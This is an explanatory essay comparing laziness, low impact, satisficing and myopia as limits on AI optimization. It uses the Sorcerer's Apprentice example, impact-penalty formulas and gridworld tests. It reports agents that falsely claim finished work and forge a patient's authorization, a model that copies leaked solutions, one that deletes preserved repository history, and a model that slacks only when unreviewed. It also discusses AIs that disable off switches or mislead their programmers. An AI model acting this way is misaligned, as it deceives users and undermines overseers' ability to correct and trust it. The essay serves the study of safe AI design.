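# Laziness, low impact, satisficing and myopia: four different ways an AI could hold back

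## What an AI's restraint could limit

An AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm if nothing limits how hard it pursues that goal. AI safety researchers have proposed several such limits, including four that are often confused: laziness, low impact, satisficing and myopia. All four are restraint properties, meaning they limit how an agent (a system that chooses actions for their expected results) pursues its goal, rather than what the goal is.

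The standard illustration is the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" part of Disney's 1940 film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on keeping advanced AI under control, argued in Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator* that the cartoon is a much better picture of the danger than the Terminator films. The broom causes the flood by doing exactly what its instructions amount to, not by turning on Mickey.

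### Why the broom keeps pouring

MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk Soares gave at Google, recasts the broom as a computer program. Mickey writes a score for it: 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty. For each plan open to the broom, including doing nothing, the program predicts what might happen and calculates the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Since the score can only be 1 or 0, a plan's expected score is the probability that it leaves the cauldron full. The program then picks the plan with the highest expected score. An agent that always does this is called a maximizer.

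Mickey's score looks modest. The broom earns the top score for filling one cauldron, rather than a point per bucket, so it gains nothing directly from overfilling. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, the job also has a deadline of one o'clock, which limits the goal to a few hours. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, set out much of his thinking on AI there in the mid-2010s.)

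The problem is the word "expected". The broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. Its camera might be faulty, its memory might be corrupted, the cauldron might have a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the current water level. A careful reasoner keeps some doubt about any matter of fact (statisticians call this Cromwell's rule), so the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full approaches 1 but never reaches it.

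Suppose that if the broom stops now, there is a 99.9% chance that the cauldron is full, and that one more bucket makes it 99.95%. The second plan's expected score is higher by 0.0005. A person wouldn't wet the floor for that, but the score doesn't include the wet floor, so a maximizer adds the bucket. It then adds another, or a second camera to check the first, or a guard on the door. Each plan scores slightly higher than the one before and takes more work, until the broom reaches the most effort it can exert.

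The other stock example comes from Arbital's *Mild optimization*. A user asks an AI to paint one car pink, and the AI's score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. Even so, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success outranks a plan with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly likelier that at least one car is pink, then that is the best plan. More generally, according to the same page, an agent will use up all the energy it can get if for every prospect there is a better one that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy).

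Real tasks may not fully meet that condition. Gains in certainty shrink quickly, and at some point another bucket might crack the cauldron and lower the odds. A maximizer would stop when it could no longer raise the probability of success, but there is no reason to expect that point to be near the one where Mickey would have considered the job done.

Real programs can't examine every plan, but that doesn't help much either. Soares grants this limit and calls his broom's search a "sorta-argmax", meaning it finds the best plan it can with the computing power it has. A weak broom might stop at one cauldron of water only because its search doesn't find a cleverer plan, and this accidental restraint wears off as the broom gets better at searching.

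Soares attributes the flood both to the broom's maximizing and to Mickey's score, which left out nearly everything else Mickey cares about. He writes out a fuller version with −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death, +0.2 if the result is funny, and "a whole lot more". The fuller score would change the broom's choice. If the extra bucket carries even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flood, that risk lowers the expected score by 0.01, twenty times what the bucket adds. A broom with a complete and correct score would need no restraint.

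But nobody knows how to finish that list, and an unfinished one is dangerous because a system that optimizes some variables will often push the ones its objective ignores to extreme values, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell says in a passage that Soares quotes. Restraint properties are for designers who expect the list to be incomplete.

### Resources and the off switch

Besides more buckets, a maximizer has reasons to want things that have nothing to do with cauldrons, such as money, tools and computing power. An agent with more of these resources can still carry out every plan it could before, and some new ones. Leaving aside what it takes to get them, extra resources can therefore raise the best expected score available to the agent and can't lower it. The argument doesn't depend on the goal, so it applies to pink cars as well as to water.

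Staying switched on is useful for the same reason. In Russell's example, a robot sent to the supermarket for milk takes the much safer of two routes even if it has no fear of death, because a wrecked robot can't bring back milk. The same reasoning applies if the broom has an off switch, since a broom that is off can't top up a leaking cauldron. A capable enough system would find ways around the switch. Soares suggests that it might copy itself to the internet or persuade its programmers that it is safer than it is. Very different goals favour the same intermediate steps, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

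It holds for most goals but not all. An agent whose only goal was to be off would not guard its power supply. Soares tries to exploit this by rewriting the score so that, once someone presses a suspend button, the broom earns its point for being suspended instead of for a full cauldron. This fails because the broom will then try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, depending on whether being suspended or filling the cauldron looks easier.

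### Four things to limit

The broom that floods the workshop goes too far in several ways. It never stops working, it soaks a whole room when its job was to fill a cauldron, and it won't settle for a 99.9% chance of success. If it is guarding against leaks that might open next week, it is also planning too far ahead. A designer could limit any one of these excesses without limiting the others.

- An agent with minimal effort, or laziness, prefers, among the plans that do the job, the one that costs it least in computation, energy, time or steps.
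- A low-impact agent prefers plans that, apart from the task itself, leave the world close to some baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing.
- A satisficer accepts any plan whose score reaches a set threshold.
- A myopic agent has a short horizon, the horizon being the length of time over which outcomes count, so later outcomes do not affect what it chooses.

These four quantities have different units. Effort is measured in joules or processor hours, impact as some distance between two states of the world, a threshold on the score's own scale, and a horizon in time. Effort and impact are probably the easiest to confuse, since hard work and big changes usually go together in human life, but leaving a tap running takes no effort and can flood a workshop.

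*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) lists similarly varied ways an AI could go wrong when ordered to paint all the world's cars pink. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can handle any intellectual task.) The AI might paint everything in sight to be sure of covering anything that might count as a car, which is a refusal to settle for a good score. It might use tiny self-replicating machines that go on copying themselves after the last car is done, which is a problem of too much impact. Or it might paint the cars white and shine pink light on them, because white paint is cheaper. This last AI is economizing rather than trying too hard, so a stronger preference for cheap plans would make it worse.

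### Where the limit sits

A designer who has chosen which quantity to limit must still decide where to put the restraint. The broom's program has a score, a search through plans and a rule for choosing among them, and the restraint can go into any of the three. It can also go into the training that produces the program.

The most obvious place to put restraint is in the goal. Mickey could subtract something from the score for every bucket carried, or for every object in the workshop that ends up wet. The broom would still choose plans by the same rule, so it would still be a maximizer, and it would now maximize the restraint along with everything else. Arbital's article on mild optimization describes this worry about low impact. An AI told to paint one car pink, with a penalty for impact, would try as hard as possible to drive every other change towards zero, and that effort might itself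 produce strange behaviour. Mild optimization means looking for an adequate plan without pushing any measure to its extreme, including the measure of impact.

A designer can instead leave the score alone and change the rule from "take the highest" to "take anything above 0.95". Or the designer can limit the search by capping how many plans the program looks at or how long it thinks. Soares mentions a version in which the system would work only within a few approved domains, none of which includes the question of whether someone is about to shut it down.

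"Satisficing" can describe an AI's goal, its rule for choosing plans, or the orders it is given, so two people could agree that an AI should satisfice and mean different designs. Arbital's account of the broom uses the first two senses. It calls the original 1-or-0 score a "satisficing utility function" because an outcome is either satisfactory or it isn't, and nothing scores higher than satisfactory. A broom with that goal floods the workshop. Arbital then describes a broom that is an "expected utility satisficer", which accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. This broom can fill the cauldron and stop. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* uses the word more loosely, calling orders "satisficing" if an AI can carry them out with a bounded amount of effort and resources.

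Low impact has the same ambiguity. Another Arbital article, *Low impact*, says it might be a feature of the AI's score or of how the AI optimizes, and that the choice would matter a good deal once the AI started to build other AIs. A limit on one part of a system also doesn't automatically apply to the other parts. Soares points out that a system with a modest overall task may contain a subprocess that tries to cut memory use as far as possible, and that subprocess is a maximizer whatever the top-level goal is.

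Training is the least direct of the four places, but it may be the only practical one for systems that learn their behaviour. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine practice problems that penalize an AI for doing too much, trying harder than a problem requires, or persisting when the effort is disproportionate. They expect this to produce a "surface patch", a disposition that would not last once the AI became very capable, but they offer no experiment to support this prediction. They also doubt that companies would try such training, because persistence makes AI agents profitable.

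Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, put more faith in learning. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2016 page, he argued that most of the items on it are simply things a user would weigh when judging a plan. People would reject plans with huge side effects, so an AI that learned to predict their judgments would learn to avoid such plans. He preferred to turn nearly everything into an ordinary learning problem first and see which parts stayed hard. A reply to him under Arbital's article on task-directed AGI rested on a guess that "don't change things needlessly, and report the large changes you expect" is probably much easier to teach than everything people value, though still far from trivial. The two sides disagreed over whether restraint is a simple idea that designers can isolate or one more part of human judgment, and neither had a system to test this on.

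### How the four came to be compared

Some of these ideas are older than the comparison between them. The index page *Mild Optimization* lists Stuart Armstrong's October 2011 post "Satisficers want to become maximisers" and Jessica Taylor's September 2015 post on quantilizers, which are agents that pick at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of plans.

A 2016 Arbital page by Yudkowsky lists low impact and mild optimization as separate open problems, and also distinguishes mild optimization from satisficing. Soares's talk makes much the same division. According to a note to the transcript, MIRI calls "don't try too hard" mild optimization, while work on avoiding large unanticipated consequences falls under impact measures. The terminology was already imprecise, and the Arbital article on mild optimization offers thirteen other names for it, including "adequate optimization", which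 suggests a threshold, and "parsimonious optimization", which suggests thrift.

Myopia was added to this group of ideas later. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky (2022) announced that he was writing, as part of a collaborative online novel, a list of principles for an AI built to do one limited job without destroying the world. ("Corrigibility" is, loosely, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) He claimed most of the principles as his own, including low impact, but credited quantilization to Taylor and was not sure who had first put myopia in this group. He also remarked that ideas on the level of low impact are easy to propose and much harder to solve. The finished list has separate entries for low impact, mild optimization and myopia, but includes effort only as one of the bounds on the task.

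The 2025 supplement, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for general readers, again blurs some of the distinctions. Their imagined AI is a "lazy, easily satisfied person", as if the two adjectives went together, though elsewhere on the same page they separate them. They describe asking people who claim to have no grand ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it for them. Somebody who avoids all unnecessary work may still want very large changes in the world, provided that they take little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish the person who hates work, and so tries to minimize it, from the person who does whatever gets the job done and then stops, with no particular interest in keeping the work to a minimum.

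## Minimal effort

Mickey could ask for a lazy broom in at least three ways, and the resulting brooms would behave differently once the job got hard. Let G(p) be the expected goal score of a plan p, and E(p) the effort the plan requires from the agent.

- Least effort: among the plans with G(p) ≥ s, take the one with the smallest E(p).
- Priced effort: take the plan with the largest G(p) − λE(p), where λ is the price of a unit of effort.
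- Capped effort: among the plans with E(p) ≤ B, take the one with the largest G(p).

Least effort is laziness in the strict sense. The number s sets how good a plan must be to count as doing the job. With s at 0.95, the broom chooses the plan that takes the least effort among those with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. The rule doesn't limit how much effort that plan may take, so if the only way to reach 95% takes a year and a city's electricity, the broom carries it out. If no plan reaches 95%, the rule selects no plan, and the designer has to add a fallback, such as "stop and report".

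A broom penalized for effort gives up on hard jobs. Suppose it loses 0.001 points for each bucket it carries. The maximizer's extra bucket added only 0.0005 to the expected score, so this broom doesn't carry it. And since the goal score can't exceed 1, any plan that takes more than 1,000 buckets is worse than doing nothing. This limit on effort exists only because the score has a maximum. If Mickey offered a point for every cauldron filled, and each cauldron took twenty buckets, the broom would gain 1 point and lose 0.02 per cauldron, so it would never stop.

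A maximizing broom with a cap on how many buckets it can use does its best until it reaches the cap, so it may leave a hard job half done. The cap doesn't make it lazy on an easy job. If the job needs 20 buckets and the broom is allowed 500, it will use the other 480 for tiny gains in certainty that the job is done.

Henage (2022), in *Laziness in AI*, suggested a variant of the penalty for effort. At any moment, half of the AI's remaining score would depend on keeping its work below some threshold for the next hour. An AI that stayed below the threshold would secure 50% of its score in the first hour, 75% by the end of the second and 87.5% by the end of the third. After eight hours it would have more than 99%, leaving almost nothing to earn from the task itself. The AI would also face no penalty for working just under the threshold.

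Commercial language models now have an effort setting, usually from "none" or "low" to "max", but it doesn't match any of the three formulas. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared the settings on eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* and concluded that effort works more like a multiplier than a budget. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

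### What counts as effort

All three formulas need a measure of E(p), and there are several candidates. In the comments on Henage's post, Jon Garcia suggested the physical energy needed to reach a goal and the computation needed to plan how to reach it. These two measures can rank the same plans in opposite orders. For example, carrying twenty buckets takes much more physical energy than rigging up a hose, but less planning.

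Garcia noted that computation, like physical work, can be measured in joules, so one could add the two together. Lifting ten litres of water by one metre takes about 100 joules, so lifting twenty such buckets takes about 2,000. A processor drawing 500 watts uses that much in four seconds. A broom that minimized total energy would therefore haul the water rather than spend five seconds thinking about an easier way. It would also tend to spend less time thinking about side effects.

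Language models show the same conflict between measures. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on tasks it solved at every setting. With reasoning switched off, it did no hidden reasoning, so it was at its laziest by that measure. But it needed an average of 21.5 model calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort. Each call had to process the growing record of earlier ones, and the total bill was 4.58 times as high.

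Since only the agent's own costs count, work that it pushes onto the user, or onto anyone else, is free.

### What laziness prevents

*Termination Lag* (2026) tracked real runs of coding agents from the first edit to the end and found that agents, including ones built on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, often keep working after they have solved the task. It gives the example of two agents that make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits it at once, while the other takes 40 more steps to rerun tests and review its own changes. Both get the same credit on standard benchmarks.

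Some of this checking is reasonable, because the agent can't be sure that its edit is right. A least-effort agent would stop as soon as its own estimate of success passed the standard. By contrast, when Sun and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5 from its lowest to its highest annotated reasoning setting, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed both times, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed both times, where the extra checking didn't change the result.

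Extra work can do damage as well as waste money. On one task, the GLM-5.2 model at maximum effort rewrote a code repository's history and removed a saved version it was supposed to preserve, while its lower-effort run passed. With only one run at each setting, the difference may be due to chance, but a lazier agent has fewer opportunities to cause this sort of side effect.

Laziness also rules out elaborate schemes when a plain method works. Copying itself onto other computers, buying a second camera and posting a guard on the door would each take the broom more effort than carrying water. For ordinary jobs, this prevents much of what people fear from a maximizer. It helps much less when the job has no plain method, as with curing a disease, because a least-effort agent will then accept whatever the easiest successful plan involves.

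### Cheap changes and faked results

Laziness protects against a bad plan only when that plan takes more effort than the good one. In Garcia's example, an AI that values smiling faces could speak kindly to people or wire up their facial muscles. He expected a lazy AI to choose kind words because the wiring takes far more energy, which it does. But when the bad plan takes less effort, as with leaving a tap running, a lazy AI would favour the bad plan.

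Faking the work often takes little effort too. A designer usually can't give an agent the goal of finishing the job, only of passing a check that the job is finished, and a least-effort agent will exploit any gap between the two. If the check is a set of software tests, deleting the tests that fail may take less work than fixing the code.

Real agents do cut corners, though apparently not to save effort. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) had 14 models act as patient advocates in 47 simulated cases based on real ones. In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Sixteen runs of this case reached every required outcome, but all sixteen submitted a consent form containing a false authorization from the patient. One agent ticked a box to confirm that the patient had reviewed when the consent would end, though it had never asked him.

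Across the benchmark, successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for successful runs that broke none, even though this behavior looks lazy. Some of that gap arises because harder cases produce both longer runs and more broken rules, so Vasudevan and colleagues also compared runs by the same model on the same case. In these 75 pairs, the rule-breaking run was still six steps longer on average, and it was the shorter one in only a third of them.

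Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with copied answers. Their coding tasks came with a project history that sometimes contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at its "extra high" setting. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it still tried to look answers up online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high. These figures come from one model with one run per task, but they suggest that lowering the effort setting would reduce this kind of cheating in current models. A true effort-minimizer might behave differently.

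### Lazy but not satisfied

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that laziness would not keep a very capable AI harmless. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Laziness limits how much work an agent will do. It doesn't limit how much the agent would like to see changed.
2. An agent that makes no large changes may still want some, and hold back only because they are too much trouble.
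3. As an agent gets smarter and better resourced, it can change more with the same effort.
4. So a lazy agent that becomes capable enough will find some of the large changes it wants within easy reach.

The example of a genie who offers to wipe out malaria supports the second step. The genie does the work and lists the wish's unforeseen side effects, worst first, so the person's answer depends only on what they want. Anyone who would then accept was not content with the world as it was. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* adds that many people who seem lazy will grab all the resources they can in a board game, where that is easy.

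The third step follows from the formula for penalized effort. An agent makes a change worth v if v is greater than λE, where E is the effort the change takes and λ is the penalty per unit of effort. If the agent becomes more able and needs only a hundredth of the effort, the effect is the same as dividing λ by 100. To keep restraining the agent as it improved, its designers would have to raise λ or, if they capped effort instead, lower the cap.

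The second step is the weakest because it relies on people, who want many things. A broom that wants only one full cauldron has nothing to ask a genie for once the cauldron is full. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by noting that an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied. One open-ended want among many modest ones is therefore enough, and they don't think anyone can reliably control which wants an AI ends up with. They may be right, but that is a problem with controlling an AI's goals, and it would exist even if nobody had proposed laziness. Most people would also approve of ending malaria, so the example shows that lazy people would accept large changes, but not that they would accept terrible ones.

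An argument from online forums about AI risk has a more comforting conclusion. Computing power is expensive, so developers favour systems that get impressive results with little of it. Where results are hard to check, faking the work or flattering the person who rates it often takes the least computation. Such systems would be misaligned, pursuing something other than what their users want. But trying to take over the world would be extremely hard and would probably fail, and these systems would have much easier ways to get good ratings. On this view, the danger is bad work that passes for good work, perhaps throughout a government, rather than extinction. A terrorist who asked such an AI for a weapon might also get one that looked convincing but didn't work.

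This argument has a gap near the start, because although developers do want models that are cheap to run, such models needn't prefer plans that take little effort. Commercial pressure also works against laziness. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI companies have already retrained models that seemed a bit lazy to make them try harder, and its *Can we just make it lazy?* points out that users don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests.

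The main disagreement is over whether large changes will keep taking a lot of effort. If ability keeps growing, the third step of the argument from Yudkowsky and Soares applies to taking over the world as much as to anything else. The forum argument's reply is that systems rewarded for faking would never become that able. The coding results give this limited support. When Sun and colleagues closed off the leaked solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of its apparent skill therefore probably came from copying, but most of it remained. Tests also catch many fakes in coding, and the reply is more plausible for subjects where answers are hard to check.

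Yudkowsky and Soares are right that laziness can't guarantee small changes, but they don't show that a lazy AI would probably make catastrophic ones. The forum argument gives a fair reason to expect a lazy AI to attempt fewer catastrophic changes while these remain hard work. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a lazy agent might build a hard-working servant and that its laziness would not last, but both objections depend on what the agent builds or becomes.

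### Models that under-deliver

Users often complain that language models are lazy in a more everyday sense, when they leave out parts of a request. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (December 2025), Ma and Liu tried to measure this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used three prompts: a question on quantum mechanics with several required topics, a request for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, and a request for a 1,000-word essay. Each model answered once in its most predictable mode and once with more randomness and an extra instruction to be exhaustive.

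In the predictable mode, GPT-4o wrote a 326-word essay, listed five of the eight challenges and missed two of the five quantum topics. DeepSeek's essay was 130 words long. With the extra instruction, the essays grew to 988 and 712 words, so both models could write far more than they had. But GPT-4o's list of challenges got slightly shorter. Ma and Liu suspect that human raters had taught the models to be brief, but they didn't test this.

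The study provides limited evidence because it used only three prompts and two models, and GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared. The two modes differed in randomness as well as instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of asking for more. Omissions can also have causes other than laziness. Ma and Liu point out that a model with a 90% chance of following any one instruction has only about a 35% chance of following all of ten.

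Larger studies from 2026 test agents on tasks with many steps. Of the 1,974 runs in *BABA-Bench*, 1,053 were incomplete, and in 71% of those the agent declared the case finished. Only 219 runs reached the limit of 150 actions. Vasudevan and colleagues found that when agents clearly claimed to have completed a case, the claim was false 32% of the time.

The habit gets worse as tasks get longer. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated business tasks of increasing size. Some agents submitted a final answer that failed when they had met less than a quarter of their goals and had more than half of their tool calls left. These cases made up 2.4% of failed final answers on the smallest tasks and 54.0% on the largest.

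How often agents stop early also depends on the software around them. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents from unfinished but recoverable work. They stopped too soon in 40 of 66 runs with an ordinary controller, and never with a rule that required evidence of completion, though the rule had drawbacks. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), where agents had to mark their own progress, premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of runs.

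### Habit or preference

An agent that stops early might be saving effort, but it might also wrongly believe it has finished or not know what to do next. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tested 17 models on long computing tasks, often traced early exits to poor self-checking. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a working route through each case, the models' rates of finishing without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. This suggests that the agents had been unsure what to do rather than unwilling to do it, although a ready-made route also saves effort, so a lazy agent would have improved too.

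Other shortfalls look mechanical. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) gave models 992 programming problems and found that they skipped whole blocks, such as numbers 101 to 200, without saying so. If the models had been avoiding hard problems, the gaps would have been scattered through the set.

Developers can also make a model look lazy without changing the model. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort of Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the screen seem frozen. Users then complained for weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the underlying model had stayed the same and that two other changes to the product were also to blame. One was an instruction to write less, which LeadDev describes as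 a limit of 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic found that this instruction, combined with other prompt changes, hurt code quality, and withdrew it after four days.

Ordinary tests may miss laziness that comes from the model itself. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to leave tasks unfinished only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the work. Ten standard methods of drawing out hidden behaviour failed to distinguish it from a normal model. Retraining a fraction of each model's parameters on lazy answers did distinguish them, because the secretly lazy model learned to give such answers faster.

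*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing for a real preference. The researchers offered 20 models a choice between a short and a long version of the same task, and made them do whichever they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. An agent that minimized effort would choose the short version of both. The models were more inclined to choose it when the task was tedious, and this gap tended to grow with capability. Among models that always reason before answering, the gap grew partly because the more capable ones chose longer creative tasks. The researchers measured effort by the amount of text produced, which they acknowledge is only a proxy. When they gave the models free time and a set of tools, the more capable ones generally did more with it.

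## Minimal change to the world

A lazy broom will leave a tap running if that is the easiest way to fill the cauldron. To prevent this, Mickey would have to penalize the broom for changes to the workshop instead of for its own work. If G(p) is again the expected goal score of a plan p, a low-impact agent takes the plan with the largest

G(p) − μD(p)

where D(p) is the expected distance between the world after the plan and a baseline, and μ is the penalty per unit of distance. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a formula of this kind. They wanted the goal score to have a maximum that isn't too hard to approach, and the penalty to have none, so that a huge success could never make up for a huge disruption.

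Suppose Mickey measures distance in litres of water on the floor and sets μ at 0.01. The extra bucket raised the expected score by 0.0005. If carrying it brings a 1% chance of spilling ten litres, it adds an expected 0.1 litres to the floor. The penalty is 0.001, which outweighs the gain, so the broom doesn't carry the bucket. A tap that puts 500 litres on the floor would incur a penalty of 5 points, five times the score for a full cauldron.

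But someone would only think to measure litres if they already worried about water. The hope is to find a distance general enough to cover harms nobody thought of, so that nobody has to list everything Mickey cares about. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI told to filter spam. A penalty on all large changes would keep it from shutting down the internet, even if its designers had never noticed that doing so would stop spam.

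Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a reason to think minimizing change could work. Designers can specify the task fairly easily, but they find it much harder to specify how the agent should treat everything else. Because people have already arranged most places to suit themselves, "leave things as they are" is a rough substitute for the missing instructions.

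A low-impact penalty should apply only to changes the task doesn't need. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. For example, a robot carrying boxes causes a side effect if it breaks a vase it could easily have gone around. Much of the difficulty with low impact comes from trying to write a formula that separates necessary changes from unnecessary ones.

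### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world changes by itself, so an agent penalized for every difference from the starting state is penalized when the hands of a clock move. This gives it a reason to stop the clock.

A second option is the world if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which the AI never turns on. To give this case a real probability, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the worlds where the signal got through with those where it didn't.

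This inaction baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. In an example from Krakovna and her colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 1 point for lifting it off. The baseline contains a broken vase, because the vase breaks if the agent does nothing. Suppose the agent loses 0.05 points for every step on which the world differs from that baseline, and ten steps remain after the rescue. If the agent leaves the vase safe, it loses 0.5 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt after one step, it loses only about 0.05. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects its point and then lets the vase break. The blog post *Worrying about the Vase* attributes this behaviour, called offsetting, to a symmetric distance, which penalizes saving a vase as much as breaking one.

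*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids the problem with a stepwise baseline. At each step, the agent compares its next action with doing nothing from that step on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent now loses points for putting it back on the belt.

However, some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline that looks ahead, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. An agent with the older inaction baseline would close the door. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent should leave alone whatever follows from completing the task, such as the vase being intact, but be free to undo what it did along the way, such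 as opening the door. They can state this rule for tasks with a distinct goal state, but not for tasks where the agent earns reward continuously.

Both inaction baselines also depend on doing nothing being safe, but an agent driving a car on a motorway would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna (2019) listed this problem among the open questions, along with how to define inaction outside toy environments.

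### Measuring the distance

Armstrong and Levinstein offer several distances. One describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If X means that the AI is on and V is one possible set of values for all these variables, then

D = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

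The idea is that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of the variables, so they don't have to matter in themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the measure has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

Another of their distances measures how much it would help to know that the AI was on. They take a large collection of possible goals and compare how well each is expected to turn out with the AI on and off. The impact is the largest of these gaps. Under a third distance, an AI counts as low-impact if an ideal observer, looking at random pieces of evidence from many years later, would need very many of them to tell whether anyone had switched it on. Their paper reports no experiments with any of these distances.

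Krakovna and colleagues proposed a distance that programmers could compute, at least in small worlds. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), they define how reachable a state s is from a state x:

R(x; s) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to s, and γ is a number up to 1. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, while a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ at 1, the formula gives the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

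D = (1/n) Σ max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

where n is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them.

This measure distinguishes between degrees of damage. A room whose only movable contents are two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. From the baseline, with both vases whole, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, so with γ at 1 the penalty is 1/2. After breaking both it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks, so breaking the second adds no penalty.

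Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total score the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best on that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

which they divide by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to achieve these goals if it does nothing. They call the method attainable utility preservation. Breaking a vase lowers the best possible score on every goal that involves the vase, so the agent avoids it without anyone mentioning vases.

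The absolute value bars in the formula mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with the off switch in mind. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this increase. Penalizing gains should also discourage an agent from collecting money or computing power that it doesn't need for its task.

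### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves between squares. The agent had up to 20 steps. In four worlds it earned a point for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earned a point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The side effects were pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the table, "pass" means that the agent achieved the best available outcome.

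| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| The same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
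| The same, penalizing losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The agent with no penalty did well in the vase and pallet worlds, because it had no reason to put the vase back or stop the pallet. A badly designed penalty caused the harm in both worlds.

The full method's perfect score isn't strong evidence that attainable utility is a better distance than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues ran the tests on their own method, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five too if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. They also mention that relative reachability passes the vase test when γ is 1. Rescuing the vase then incurs no penalty, since the agent could still put it back and let it break.

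More surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. Turner and colleagues generated 30 at random, none designed to describe the side effects, and found that as few as five were enough. This supports their view that most goals depend on the same few things, so preserving the ability to pursue random goals tends to preserve the ability to pursue the right one.

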